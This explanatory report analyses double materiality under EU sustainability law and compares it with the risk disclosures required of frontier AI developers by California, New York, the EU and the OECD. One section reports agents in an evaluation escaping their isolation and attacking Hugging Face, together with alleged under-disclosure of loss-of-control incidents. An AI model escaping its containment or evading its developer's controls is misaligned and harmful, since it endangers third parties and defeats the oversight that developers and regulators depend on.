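# Double materiality in risk reporting by frontier AI developers

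## What double materiality means and where European law stands

Double materiality is a principle of European company law that determines what large companies must report about sustainability. They must report sustainability matters that could affect their finances, and they must also report their activities' significant effects on people or the environment. Many other disclosure regimes, including that of the United States, apply only the financial requirement. The word "material" comes from accounting, where information is material if it could change a reader's decisions, and a company may leave out information that is not material.

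Double materiality developed out of concerns about pollution, climate change and labour conditions. It matters for AI because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can create risks for people who neither own their shares nor use their products. A report written for investors has to cover those risks only if they threaten the company's finances. It is less clear whether a double-materiality rule would lead developers to give the public more information, or more useful information, and most of the evidence comes from other industries.

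### The two tests

The legal definitions are in *ESRS 1* (2026), the general part of the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). The European Financial Reporting Advisory Group (EFRAG), a non-profit association, drafts the standards for the European Commission, which adopted the current text in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1563.

A topic has financial materiality if it has, or could reasonably have, a material influence on the company's development, financial position, performance, cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. It has impact materiality if it relates to the company's material effects, actual or potential, positive or negative, on people or the environment. Those effects may arise in the company's own operations, through its products and services, or among suppliers and customers with whom it has no direct contract. Both tests cover the short, medium and long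 term, where long term means more than five years.

A matter needs to pass only one of the two tests to be reportable, although "double" can suggest that it must pass both. The European Union settled this in the preamble to the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) of 2022, the law behind the standards. The preamble states that companies should consider each perspective in its own right and disclose matters that are material from both perspectives as well as those material from only one. Lawmakers included this clarification because a review of the earlier rules had found that companies often misunderstood or misapplied the two perspectives.

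The two sets overlap, and the overlap can change over time. An impact that costs a company nothing today may later lead to a fine, a boycott or a new law, making it financially material too. Defenders of a pure investor test can therefore argue that investor reporting would cover serious harm anyway, because over a long enough horizon such harm costs the company money, but this holds only where somebody eventually makes the company pay.

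Once a topic is judged material, ESRS 1 applies a further test to the information about it. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably influence either of two kinds of decisions. The first are decisions by investors, lenders and other creditors about providing the company with resources. The second are decisions by business partners, trade unions, employer organisations and civil society about the company's impacts and how it manages them. The European rule therefore widens the audience of a company report as well as its subject matter.

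### The investor test, ISSB and GRI

United States disclosure law defines materiality from the investor's point of view. The Supreme Court set the test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976): a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. Courts apply the same standard to decisions to buy and sell, and for events that may not happen, they weigh probability against magnitude. The same focus on investors shapes Regulation S-K, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules for the narrative parts of company filings. Item 105 of the regulation requires a company to discuss, under "risk factors", the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. Harm to outsiders can appear there because of its consequences for the investment. A chemical company would write that it may face claims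 over contamination, but Item 105 does not separately require it to describe the people whose water is affected.

The SEC's current leadership wants to tie its rules more closely to this test. In January 2026 its chair, Paul Atkins, ordered a review of Regulation S-K. According to DLA Piper's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K* (2026), the review aims to limit the regulation to what a reasonable investor would consider important for investing or voting. Atkins drew support from the *TSC* judgment, in which the Court warned against an "avalanche" of immaterial disclosure (National Law Review, *SEC Launches Comprehensive Review to Reform Regulation S-K*, 2026). In a speech that February, he said that the Commission must root its disclosure requirements in financial materiality (Atkins, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, 2026). The SEC's November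 proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), deals with executive pay and would not amend Item 105.

The European materiality test roughly combines the tests of two private standard-setters, though the detailed disclosures differ. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which the IFRS Foundation set up in 2021 alongside its accounting board, writes standards for reporting to investors, lenders and other creditors. Its general standard uses the same formula of omitting, misstating or obscuring information, but applies it only to those readers' decisions. A company's effect on its surroundings counts under ISSB standards if it could affect the company's prospects. Under the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) standards, a company reports its most significant impacts on the economy, the environment and people, including their human rights, whether or not those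 impacts affect it financially. EFRAG treats "most significant impacts" as equivalent to what the European standards call material impacts.

### How a company decides what to report

A company applies the two tests in a materiality assessment, which it carries out itself. It first maps its activities and their locations, its suppliers, the users of its products, and the workers, communities and consumers it affects. The company concentrates on areas where its business model, sector and geography make material matters likely, since ESRS 1 does not require an exhaustive search. For distant parts of the value chain, it may use regional or sector averages instead of questioning each supplier.

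The company uses the map to list its impacts, risks and opportunities. It generally starts with impacts, because many financial risks arise from them. It then adds risks with other origins, such as dependence on a scarce resource or exposure to new regulation.

Next the company judges how much each item matters. It judges a harmful impact by its severity, which has three components: scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how widespread it is) and irremediable character (how far the people or places affected could be restored to their earlier state). Any one of these can make an impact severe, so harm to a handful of people may be severe if it can't be undone. The company considers severity alone for harm that has already happened, and combines severity with likelihood for harm that may happen. For financial materiality, it combines the likelihood of an event with the size of its possible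 financial effects.

For potential human-rights impacts, ESRS 1 gives severity precedence over likelihood, so a company cannot let a low probability outweigh the gravity of the harm. Suppose a company scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiplies the two, and reports every impact that scores at least 10. A possible fatal accident with a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 1 would score only 5 and be left out. ESRS 1 does not allow a company to exclude a potential human-rights impact this way. Potential damage to an ecosystem, where no human right is at stake, is still assessed by the ordinary combination of severity and likelihood. The standard provides no formula for applying the precedence rule and no figure for how improbable a grave harm must be before a company may omit it. This gap is awkward for AI because nobody can confidently estimate the probability of the worst harms under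 discussion.

Safeguards can lower the score of a potential harm only if the company has already put them in place and can reasonably assume that they work. A policy that depends on future action does not lower the score. The company may not offset bad effects with good ones or present its compliance with the law as a positive impact.

The company then applies a threshold. ESRS 1 calls for "appropriate qualitative considerations and quantitative thresholds" but sets no number, and a company may reach its conclusions without numerical scores. It may also work from the top down, judging a whole topic from its strategy, sector and locations, and assess individual impacts only where it is not evident whether the topic is material. This saves work on obvious cases, but a rare and grave impact is easy to miss within a topic that looks unimportant as a whole.

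In its report, the company describes its policies, actions, metrics and targets for each topic above the threshold, and leaves out information that is not material. It must also disclose the judgements that most affected the result, and at every reporting date it must consider whether significant changes call for a new assessment. An outside assurance provider gives the report limited assurance, a lighter check than a financial audit. Because the company sets its own scales and threshold, the rule can require a developer to assess how severely it might harm others without ensuring that the assessment is sound.

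### A factory on a river

A hypothetical leather company has 1,500 workers and sales of €600 million, and its tannery discharges wastewater containing chromium into a river. The discharge stays within the company's permit, which has no end date. National law protects permit holders against claims, and the company's customers care about price. Downstream, 6,000 people eat fish from the river and irrigate their fields with its water. The chromium settles into the sediment and will stay there for decades.

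Because the harm is already happening, the impact test depends only on its severity, not its likelihood. Although the discharge is legal, its impact is material because the pollution damages health, reaches thousands of people and will outlast any practical clean-up. The discharge is not financially material because it costs the company nothing, and the company has no reasonable grounds to expect that it will. It still goes into the European report because passing either test is enough.

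Low flow in the same river passes only the financial test. The tannery cannot run without river water, so a dry summer could stop production for weeks and reduce earnings. But the company does not cause the drought and draws too little water to deprive anyone else, so it has no significant impact.

| Matter | Impact test | Financial test | ESRS | ISSB or US risk factors | GRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
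| Lawful chromium discharge, no expected cost | Passes | Fails | Report | Omit | Report |
| Low river flow that could halt production | Fails | Passes | Report | Report | Omit |
| The same discharge after parliament allows claims | Passes | Passes | Report | Report | Report |
| Litter in the tannery's car park | Fails | Fails | Omit | Omit | Omit |

The pollution is the same in the third case as in the first, but the company is now exposed to claims over it, so an investor-focused report would cover it.

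Under ESRS 1, if a storage tank bursts at the tannery, barriers that keep the chemicals from spreading reduce the severity that the company records for the year. Work to restore the riverbank does not, because the standard treats containment as mitigation and repair as remediation, a distinction it illustrates with an oil spill. If the company rents the tannery, it reports the pollution under its own operations, and the landlord reports it as an impact in its downstream value chain.

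### From guidelines to a narrower mandate

European law required some large companies to report in both directions before the term "double materiality" was in common use. The Commission set out the double-materiality perspective in June 2019, in non-binding guidelines on climate-related reporting. By 2022 the European Union had concluded that its earlier voluntary guidelines on non-financial reporting had done little to improve the quality of reports, and that reports would not be comparable if companies could choose any framework or none. The CSRD therefore introduced compulsory common standards and outside assurance. The Commission adopted the first ESRS in July 2023, and the first companies had to apply them to financial years starting from January 2024. The resulting reports vary a good deal.

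The law originally covered large companies generally and smaller ones with listed securities. A backlash over cost and competitiveness followed. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as Omnibus I and published on 26 February 2026, limits the reporting duty to companies and groups that exceed both 1,000 employees on average and €450 million in net turnover. The narrower scope applies in full to financial years from 2027, and member states may also exempt smaller companies in the first wave for 2025 and 2026.

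Lawmakers justified the cut by saying that the largest companies have the greatest impacts and can best bear the expense. This is roughly true of factories and retailers but less true of AI developers, since a developer with 900 employees would fall outside the duty however capable or dangerous its models were.

Omnibus I also allows a reporting company to omit trade secrets, classified information, and information whose release would endanger someone's security or, in exceptional cases, seriously prejudice the company's commercial position. The company must disclose that it has used the exemption and reconsider the omission at each reporting date. An omission under the commercial exemption must also not prevent a fair and balanced understanding of the company's principal risks and impacts, a condition that does not apply to trade secrets. ESRS 1 adds only a general duty to make every reasonable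 effort to keep the disclosure relevant, which leaves room for dispute in an industry whose test results and training methods are often confidential.

The Commission then cut back the standards themselves, adopting the revised text on 3 July 2026 after EFRAG delivered its advice in December 2025. According to the memorandum at the front of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), EFRAG's draft reduced mandatory datapoints by 61%. EFRAG expected reporting companies to save about a third of their costs over five years. It also judged that readers would lose little, but it assessed the benefits to readers mainly in qualitative terms, so the evidence on readers is not equal to the evidence on savings. EFRAG's draft let companies leave out immaterial information, but the Commission's adopted text forbids them to report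 it, with a few exceptions for clearly labelled extras. This may reduce padding, but it also makes wrong materiality decisions harder for outsiders to spot, because reports will contain less surplus information.

Parliament and Council did not object to the revised standards before their scrutiny period ended on 4 September (Linklaters, 2026). The standards appeared in the Official Journal on 21 September (Forvis Mazars, *Navigating the revised ESRS*, 2026), and the regulation entered into force on 10 November (XBRL, *Revised ESRS become law*). It applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027, so the first mandatory reports under it will come out in 2028. Companies already subject to the CSRD may apply it a year early.

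### The draft standard for companies outside the EU

Most leading frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States, so the more relevant rules for them are Articles 40a to 40d of the Accounting Directive, which the CSRD inserted to cover groups whose ultimate parent is outside the EU. The EU subsidiary or branch must publish the report, but the report covers the parent's whole group. EFRAG is drafting a dedicated standard, ESRS-40a. Although the standard originates in the CSRD, EFRAG's *Exposure Draft ESRS for Certain Non-EU Undertakings in Accordance with Article 40a* (2026) uses impact materiality alone, rather than double materiality, to determine what the report contains. An impact that also threatens the company's finances is still reported as an impact, but the draft leaves out disclosures on financial risks, opportunities, resilience and dependencies.

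Article 40a requires a group to report if it had net turnover in the EU of more than €450 million in each of the last two consecutive financial years and has an EU subsidiary or branch with turnover above €200 million. It has no headcount test. Before Omnibus I, the thresholds were €150 million for the group and €40 million for a branch. For these groups, the Accounting Directive (European Union, 2025) defines net turnover as revenue under the framework that the group uses for its own accounts, so an American company would count revenue as it does in its American accounts.

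US frontier developers could therefore fall under the standard. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have European sales far above these figures. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic are covered depends on how much they earn in the EU and which entity books the revenue. ICAEW's *EU consults on sustainability reporting for non-EU companies* cites an EFRAG estimate of 630 to 870 companies in scope, with the United States among the countries with the most. Slaughter and May's *CSRD update EFRAG launches public consultation on reporting standards* (2026) notes that a foreign group with large EU sales but comparatively small EU subsidiaries may now face only this narrower regime. A developer that sells into the EU without a subsidiary or branch there is not covered, but the Commission must report by 30 April 2031 on whether to extend the law to such companies.

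None of this is binding yet. According to EFRAG's *ESRS for Certain Non-EU Undertakings in Accordance with Article 40a* (2026), the consultation closed on 31 October 2026, and reporting will be compulsory for financial years from 1 January 2028. EFRAG plans to deliver its advice in January 2027, and the Commission will then hold its own consultation before adopting the standard (EFRAG, 2026). The first reports are due in 2029.

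Two features of the draft could limit what the public learns. If the parent refuses to hand over information, the European subsidiary publishes what it has and states that the rest is missing. And for every subject except climate, a group may report only the impacts connected with its EU activities or with products sold in the EU, provided it can identify those impacts in a meaningful way. A carmaker can feasibly separate out the impacts of a model built for Europe, but this is much harder for an AI model that serves every market at once, where one user's misuse can injure people on another continent. EFRAG asked respondents whether the mixed approach was workable, so this option may still change.

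A developer with shares listed in New York would cover financial materiality in its SEC filings, for investors, and impact materiality in a European report, for everyone else, so a reader would have to combine the two.

Neither ESRS 1 nor the draft for foreign groups contains a topic specific to AI. The list in EFRAG's standard covers climate, pollution, water, biodiversity, resource use, workers, affected communities, consumers and business conduct. Some AI harms, such as those to privacy, children and personal safety, as well as discrimination, fit under consumers and end-users. There is no heading for the misuse of a model in a cyberattack on third parties, or for the loss of human control over an AI system. A company that finds a material impact outside the list must write "entity-specific" disclosures and consider how comparable they are with others in its sector. A common template for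 the AI sector looks unlikely, because Omnibus I removed the Commission's power to adopt binding sector standards, though it still lets the Commission issue guidance. Without a template, each developer would choose its own measures of misuse or loss of control.

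## What frontier AI developers already disclose about risks to society

The European standards have no heading for the misuse of AI models or the loss of control over them, but newer rules written for AI cover both. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and New York will do so from January 2027. The EU has a code of practice for the most capable models, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects voluntary reports. Developers also publish their own documents, and began doing so before any of these rules existed. A double-materiality duty would add something only where it made developers disclose information that people can't already find.

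### What developers must publish in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The Act has no headcount test, so it could cover the 900-person developer that falls outside the European law. A developer that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue would have to publish only some basic facts.

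California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". According to the statute's text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the framework describes how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it uses outside evaluators. It also covers the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to incidents, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The law also requires the developer to comply with its own framework.

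The other public document is a transparency report, published with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer gives details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card counts as the transparency report if it contains all the required information. The statute prescribes no common tests or measures, so readers may be unable to compare two developers' models even when both developers comply.

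Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm Davis Polk (2025) explains.

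New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026). It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. One difference is that it gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department is used to demanding information from companies, and its rules may eventually make New York's reports more detailed than California's. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according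 to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Reports that only officials see

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A developer can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a transparency report on it. However, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries.

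Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's deadline for incident reports is 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

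Californians cannot obtain the incident reports or the internal-use summaries through a public records request. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature and the governor, but those copies may omit passages that companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, with the information aggregated and the companies' names removed. That report may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but it will not show which developers had them.

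The secrecy follows in part from the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks to inform future policy. Officials can use such evidence even if the public never sees it, but double-materiality reports are also meant for trade unions and civil society.

An incident in July 2026 exposed a more basic gap. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's later complaint said about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Yet Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet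 the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

The statutory definition helps explain Snow's answer. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. An intrusion that injures nobody and costs far less than a billion dollars can qualify only if the model deceived its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

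OpenAI's public disclosures may also have been incomplete. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November, alleging among other things that it had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on the allegation.

Calls to widen the law came quickly. OpenAI, which had once opposed the statute, asked California in August to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) then called for recommendations on extending the definition of reportable incidents to a range of loss-of-control cases. The resulting proposals, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident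 reporting and more transparency about the use of AI to develop AI, but they are not yet law. Wider reporting would also be of little help to the public while the records exemption stands. It might help officials less than they hope too, because state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep, as LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*.

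### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against attack (as summarised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explains how providers can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply even to providers that don't sign.

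The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Even so, according to a statement by the chapter's drafters on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the Commission's AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market.

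The central document is a Safety and Security Model Report, which a signatory gives the AI Office before putting a model on the market. According to the law firm BCLP, the report covers the systemic risks the company has identified, its analysis of them and its mitigations. Signatories also report serious incidents to the AI Office, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

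Measure 10.2 of the code asks signatories to publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, and only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Of these rules, Europe's probably require the fullest account of risk, but the full version goes to a regulator.

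### Voluntary reports to the OECD

The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023, produced a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Participants answer questions about how they identify and manage risks, govern themselves, label AI-generated content, support safety research and advance global interests. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that pledged to join the first cycle, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD released 19 reports from the first round, according to its *A milestone in international AI transparency*.

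The OECD presented a second version of the framework on 2 June 2026 and invites organisations to update their reports annually, with no penalty for missing a year (OECD, 2026). Unlike California's incident reports, every submission appears in full on a public website, but the OECD does not review, screen or verify submissions before publication. The questions concern an organisation's practices, so a developer can describe its process for handling incidents at length without saying how many it has had.

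### Safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Developers were writing safety frameworks before anyone required them. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they acknowledged this industry practice but found that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. The law therefore did more to standardise some existing documents than to create new ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine American, European and industry approaches, similarly finds that across the states, the more demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

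A safety framework sets out a company's policy for all its frontier models. A system card describes one model at its release, including its test results and safeguards. A risk report explains how dangerous the company considers its models overall at a given time, and why it considers its protections adequate. Anthropic committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months when it revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026.

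In its pilot report from October 2025, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4, then a recent model, might act against its developer's intentions in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". The report explains which dangerous routes Anthropic considered and why it thought each was unlikely, so outsiders can dispute the reasoning. Most corporate risk disclosures don't allow this. But Anthropic did not quantify the risk, and it chose the question itself.

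In its report of 26 August 2026 on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had bypassed their isolation and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. It also said that it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring. OpenAI said that the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI meant its own customers. The harm a report shows depends on whose losses it counts, so readers interested in the harm to outsiders also needed Hugging Face's statement.

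### Which harms count

All these documents deal with harm to people outside the company, so they are much closer to impact materiality than to financial materiality. SB 53 even refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", without defining "material", but it covers a much narrower set of harms than the European impact test. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. The incident must also involve a frontier model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

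If thousands of fraudsters used a model to write convincing messages and together stole $2 billion, this would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the thefts are thousands of separate incidents and a person directs each one. If a hacker guided a model step by step through an attack on a hospital, the attack would fall outside the law's cyberattack clause because a person directed it. Under the European standard, a company would judge both cases by their severity and could find either material.

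OpenAI, like legislators, has made this exclusion. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it reserved its closest attention for harms that were severe, measurable, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It defined "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, a far higher threshold than California's. A harm that builds up over ten years and that governments could in principle reverse, such as job losses, would be unlikely to qualify however large it became.

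The EU's code goes further. It names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An appendix gives examples of other risks they should consider, including risks to economic security and democratic processes and risks from the concentration of power. The developer makes the initial assessment of whether any of these other risks is a systemic risk of a particular model, much as a company under the CSRD decides which topics are material. The public may see only a summary of that assessment.

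| Main audience | Document | Harms covered | Closest materiality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | SB 53 frameworks and transparency reports; New York's from January 2027 | Catastrophic harm from a single incident | Impact, with a high fixed threshold |
| Public | Developers' own frameworks, system cards and risk reports | Mostly severe harms that the developer selects | Impact, with a threshold set by the company |
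| Public | Hiroshima reports | A broad range, described through company practices | Impact, with no threshold |
| Regulator | SB 53 internal-use summaries | Catastrophic harm from models used inside the company | Impact, with a high fixed threshold |
| Regulator | SB 53 and RAISE incident reports | Catastrophic harm, injuries from lost control or stolen weights, and some deception by models | Impact, with a fixed threshold |
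| Regulator, with conditional public summaries | EU model reports | Four named risks and others that the developer judges systemic | Impact, with a broader scope |
| Investor | Securities filings | Any harm that could materially affect the investment | Financial |

The public disclosures required of developers largely omit effects on jobs, the quality of public information and the distribution of power. One reason is that the thresholds for disclosure are high. Another is that most required reports describe a single model or incident, whereas these effects build up across many models, customers and years. A sustainability report could in principle capture them, because it covers a whole company for a whole year, including the use of its products.

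California's annual review of SB 53 is unlikely to close this gap, because its mandate does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

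## Theory: when disclosure should reduce harm to outsiders

Disclosure protects outsiders only if it changes how the developer behaves. A developer could publish a complete account of its effects on jobs, elections and public safety and still change nothing. Defenders of investor-only reporting believe that ordinary financial disclosure already changes companies' behavior, because a company that hurts people eventually loses money as a result.

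### How harm to others becomes a cost to the company

They argue that when a company harms people, victims sue it, regulators fine it and customers leave, which costs enough to matter to shareholders. In their account, managers can foresee these costs and must warn investors, who then either sell their shares or press the company to reduce the harm. If every step holds, reporting based on financial materiality covers each serious harm while there is still time to prevent it, and a separate report on impacts adds little except paperwork.

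*How ESG Issues Become Financially Material to Corporations and Their Investors* (Freiberg, Rogers and Serafeim, 2019) describes how the costs arise. Its framework is based on eight years of work at the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, not on a statistical test. Rogers founded the board to write reporting standards for investors.

At first, an industry does harm that society tolerates, either because people accept it or because they don't know how bad it is. This balance can be upset when one company goes much further than its rivals, as the drug maker Mylan did when it raised the price of a two-pack of EpiPens, injectors for severe allergic reactions, from about $104 in 2009 to $609 in 2016. It can also be upset when public expectations change while companies behave as they always have, as with climate change. Up to this point the issue is not financially material to anyone. Campaigners,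 journalists and politicians then target the worst offenders, and the issue may become material for those companies. The companies respond with apologies, discounts or promises of self-regulation, largely to avoid new laws. The issue becomes material for the whole industry only when regulation arrives or a competitor finds a way to do business with less harm.

Public pressure can quickly cost a company money. In 2020 Unilever and other large advertisers left Facebook over hate speech and disinformation, and its shares fell 8.3% in a day, a loss of $56 billion in market value. A company that expects such a reaction has good reason to address the harm before the public responds.

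But the argument requires the cost to reach the company in time, and often it doesn't. Purdue Pharma began selling its opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996, and reports of abuse emerged in 2000. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, about two decades after those reports, facing thousands of lawsuits. One estimate put the cost of prescription opioid misuse to American society at nearly $80 billion a year, though other manufacturers also contributed to that misuse. Opioid deaths built up slowly enough for journalists and lawyers to respond. An AI catastrophe that did all its damage in a week would not give them that time, though company filings can show how far smaller AI incidents have become financial risks.

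Freiberg and colleagues also argue that financial materiality depends more on perceived harm than on actual harm. Drug residues contaminate rivers and drinking water in many parts of the world, but drug companies have not had to answer for this because the public has not grasped its scale. Issues become material more readily where outsiders can easily find out what companies are doing. In the opioid case, American laws forced drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors, and the news organisation ProPublica published data on the companies' role. This is a problem for the investor-only argument, because harm becomes a financial risk once the public knows about it, but a company that reports only financial risks has no duty to tell the public.

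### Harms that never come back

Some harms never cost the company anything. If a fraudster uses one of several chatbots to write a convincing message, the victim can't tell which developer's model was involved. The law may also permit the harm, as it does with the tannery's chromium. And if the harm exceeds everything the company owns, shareholders can lose only their investment, because their liability is limited.

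A hypothetical AI developer is worth $50 billion and has no debt or insurance. Each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone uses its model to cause $5 trillion of damage, a hundred times the company's value. For a harm of size *H* with annual probability *p*, society's expected loss is *p* × *H*. If the company is worth *A*, its shareholders' expected loss is at most *p* × min(*H*, *A*), because they can lose no more than *A*. In this example, society's expected loss is $5 billion a year, of which shareholders bear at most $50 million, or 1%, and people with no stake in the company bear the rest.

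Suppose a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve the probability. It would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year, or $12.50 for every dollar spent. But it would save the shareholders only $25 million, so a company that cared only about its own value would not buy it.

The table adds two smaller hypothetical harms at the same company, both of which it would have to pay for in full.

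| Harm | Chance per year | Total harm | Expected harm to society | Expected loss to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach | 2% | $2.5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| Accident that costs as much as the company is worth | 0.1% | $50 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $5 trillion | $5 billion | $50 million |

Shareholders who consider only expected loss have no reason to distinguish between these three risks, since each has an expected loss of $50 million. That is only 0.1% of the company's value, so the company might leave out all three under the financial test. It might instead report the accident and the catastrophe, because investors may want to know about even a remote chance of losing everything. But it would describe a $50 billion loss to investors in both cases, so its report could fully satisfy the financial test without disclosing that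 the catastrophe would be a hundred times worse than the accident for everybody else.

Under the impact test, the full $5 trillion counts, and if people could die, the company cannot leave the catastrophe out just because it is unlikely. The company would still have to estimate how severe the harm could be, but the European standards do not require a dollar figure.

The calculation leaves out some reasons for caution. An investor who owns a little of every large company would lose heavily in a $5 trillion catastrophe, whichever developer caused it. *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2019, revised 2021), a review of the research, points out that investors are often also consumers and employees, and that many care about more than returns. Such investors would want the $5 trillion figure, but a filing that covers only the value of one company's shares need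 not include it.

### Why companies disclose without a mandate

A developer could publish the figure voluntarily, and an economic theory called unravelling implies that it might have little choice, even without a law requiring disclosure. Sanford Grossman, Paul Milgrom and other economists developed the theory around 1980. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and each knows its own score and can prove it. If all five stay silent, customers assume each scores the average, 50. The developers with 90 and 70 therefore gain by publishing. The three silent ones now average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 also gains by publishing, and customers can infer that the only silent developer has the lowest score.

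This works only if publishing costs nothing and customers assume the worst about silence. Christensen and colleagues give several reasons why it may fail for sustainability information. Consumers and politicians are often less sophisticated readers than investors. Competitors may profit from what a company reveals, which economists call a proprietary cost. Readers may not know whether managers have the information, and some of it is impossible to verify. Their review also cites a British study whose results conflict with the theory. When companies had to publish their gender pay gaps in 2017, those with the smallest gaps turned out to have voluntarily disclosed the least in 2015.

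All of these obstacles are likely to be serious in AI. Detailed test results could show rivals what a model can do and give them clues about how its developer trained it. If a developer says nothing about whether its model can help design a pathogen, readers can't tell whether it found that the model can or never ran the test. A duty to publish test results could also discourage testing, so a disclosure rule for AI probably needs to be paired with a rule that requires testing.

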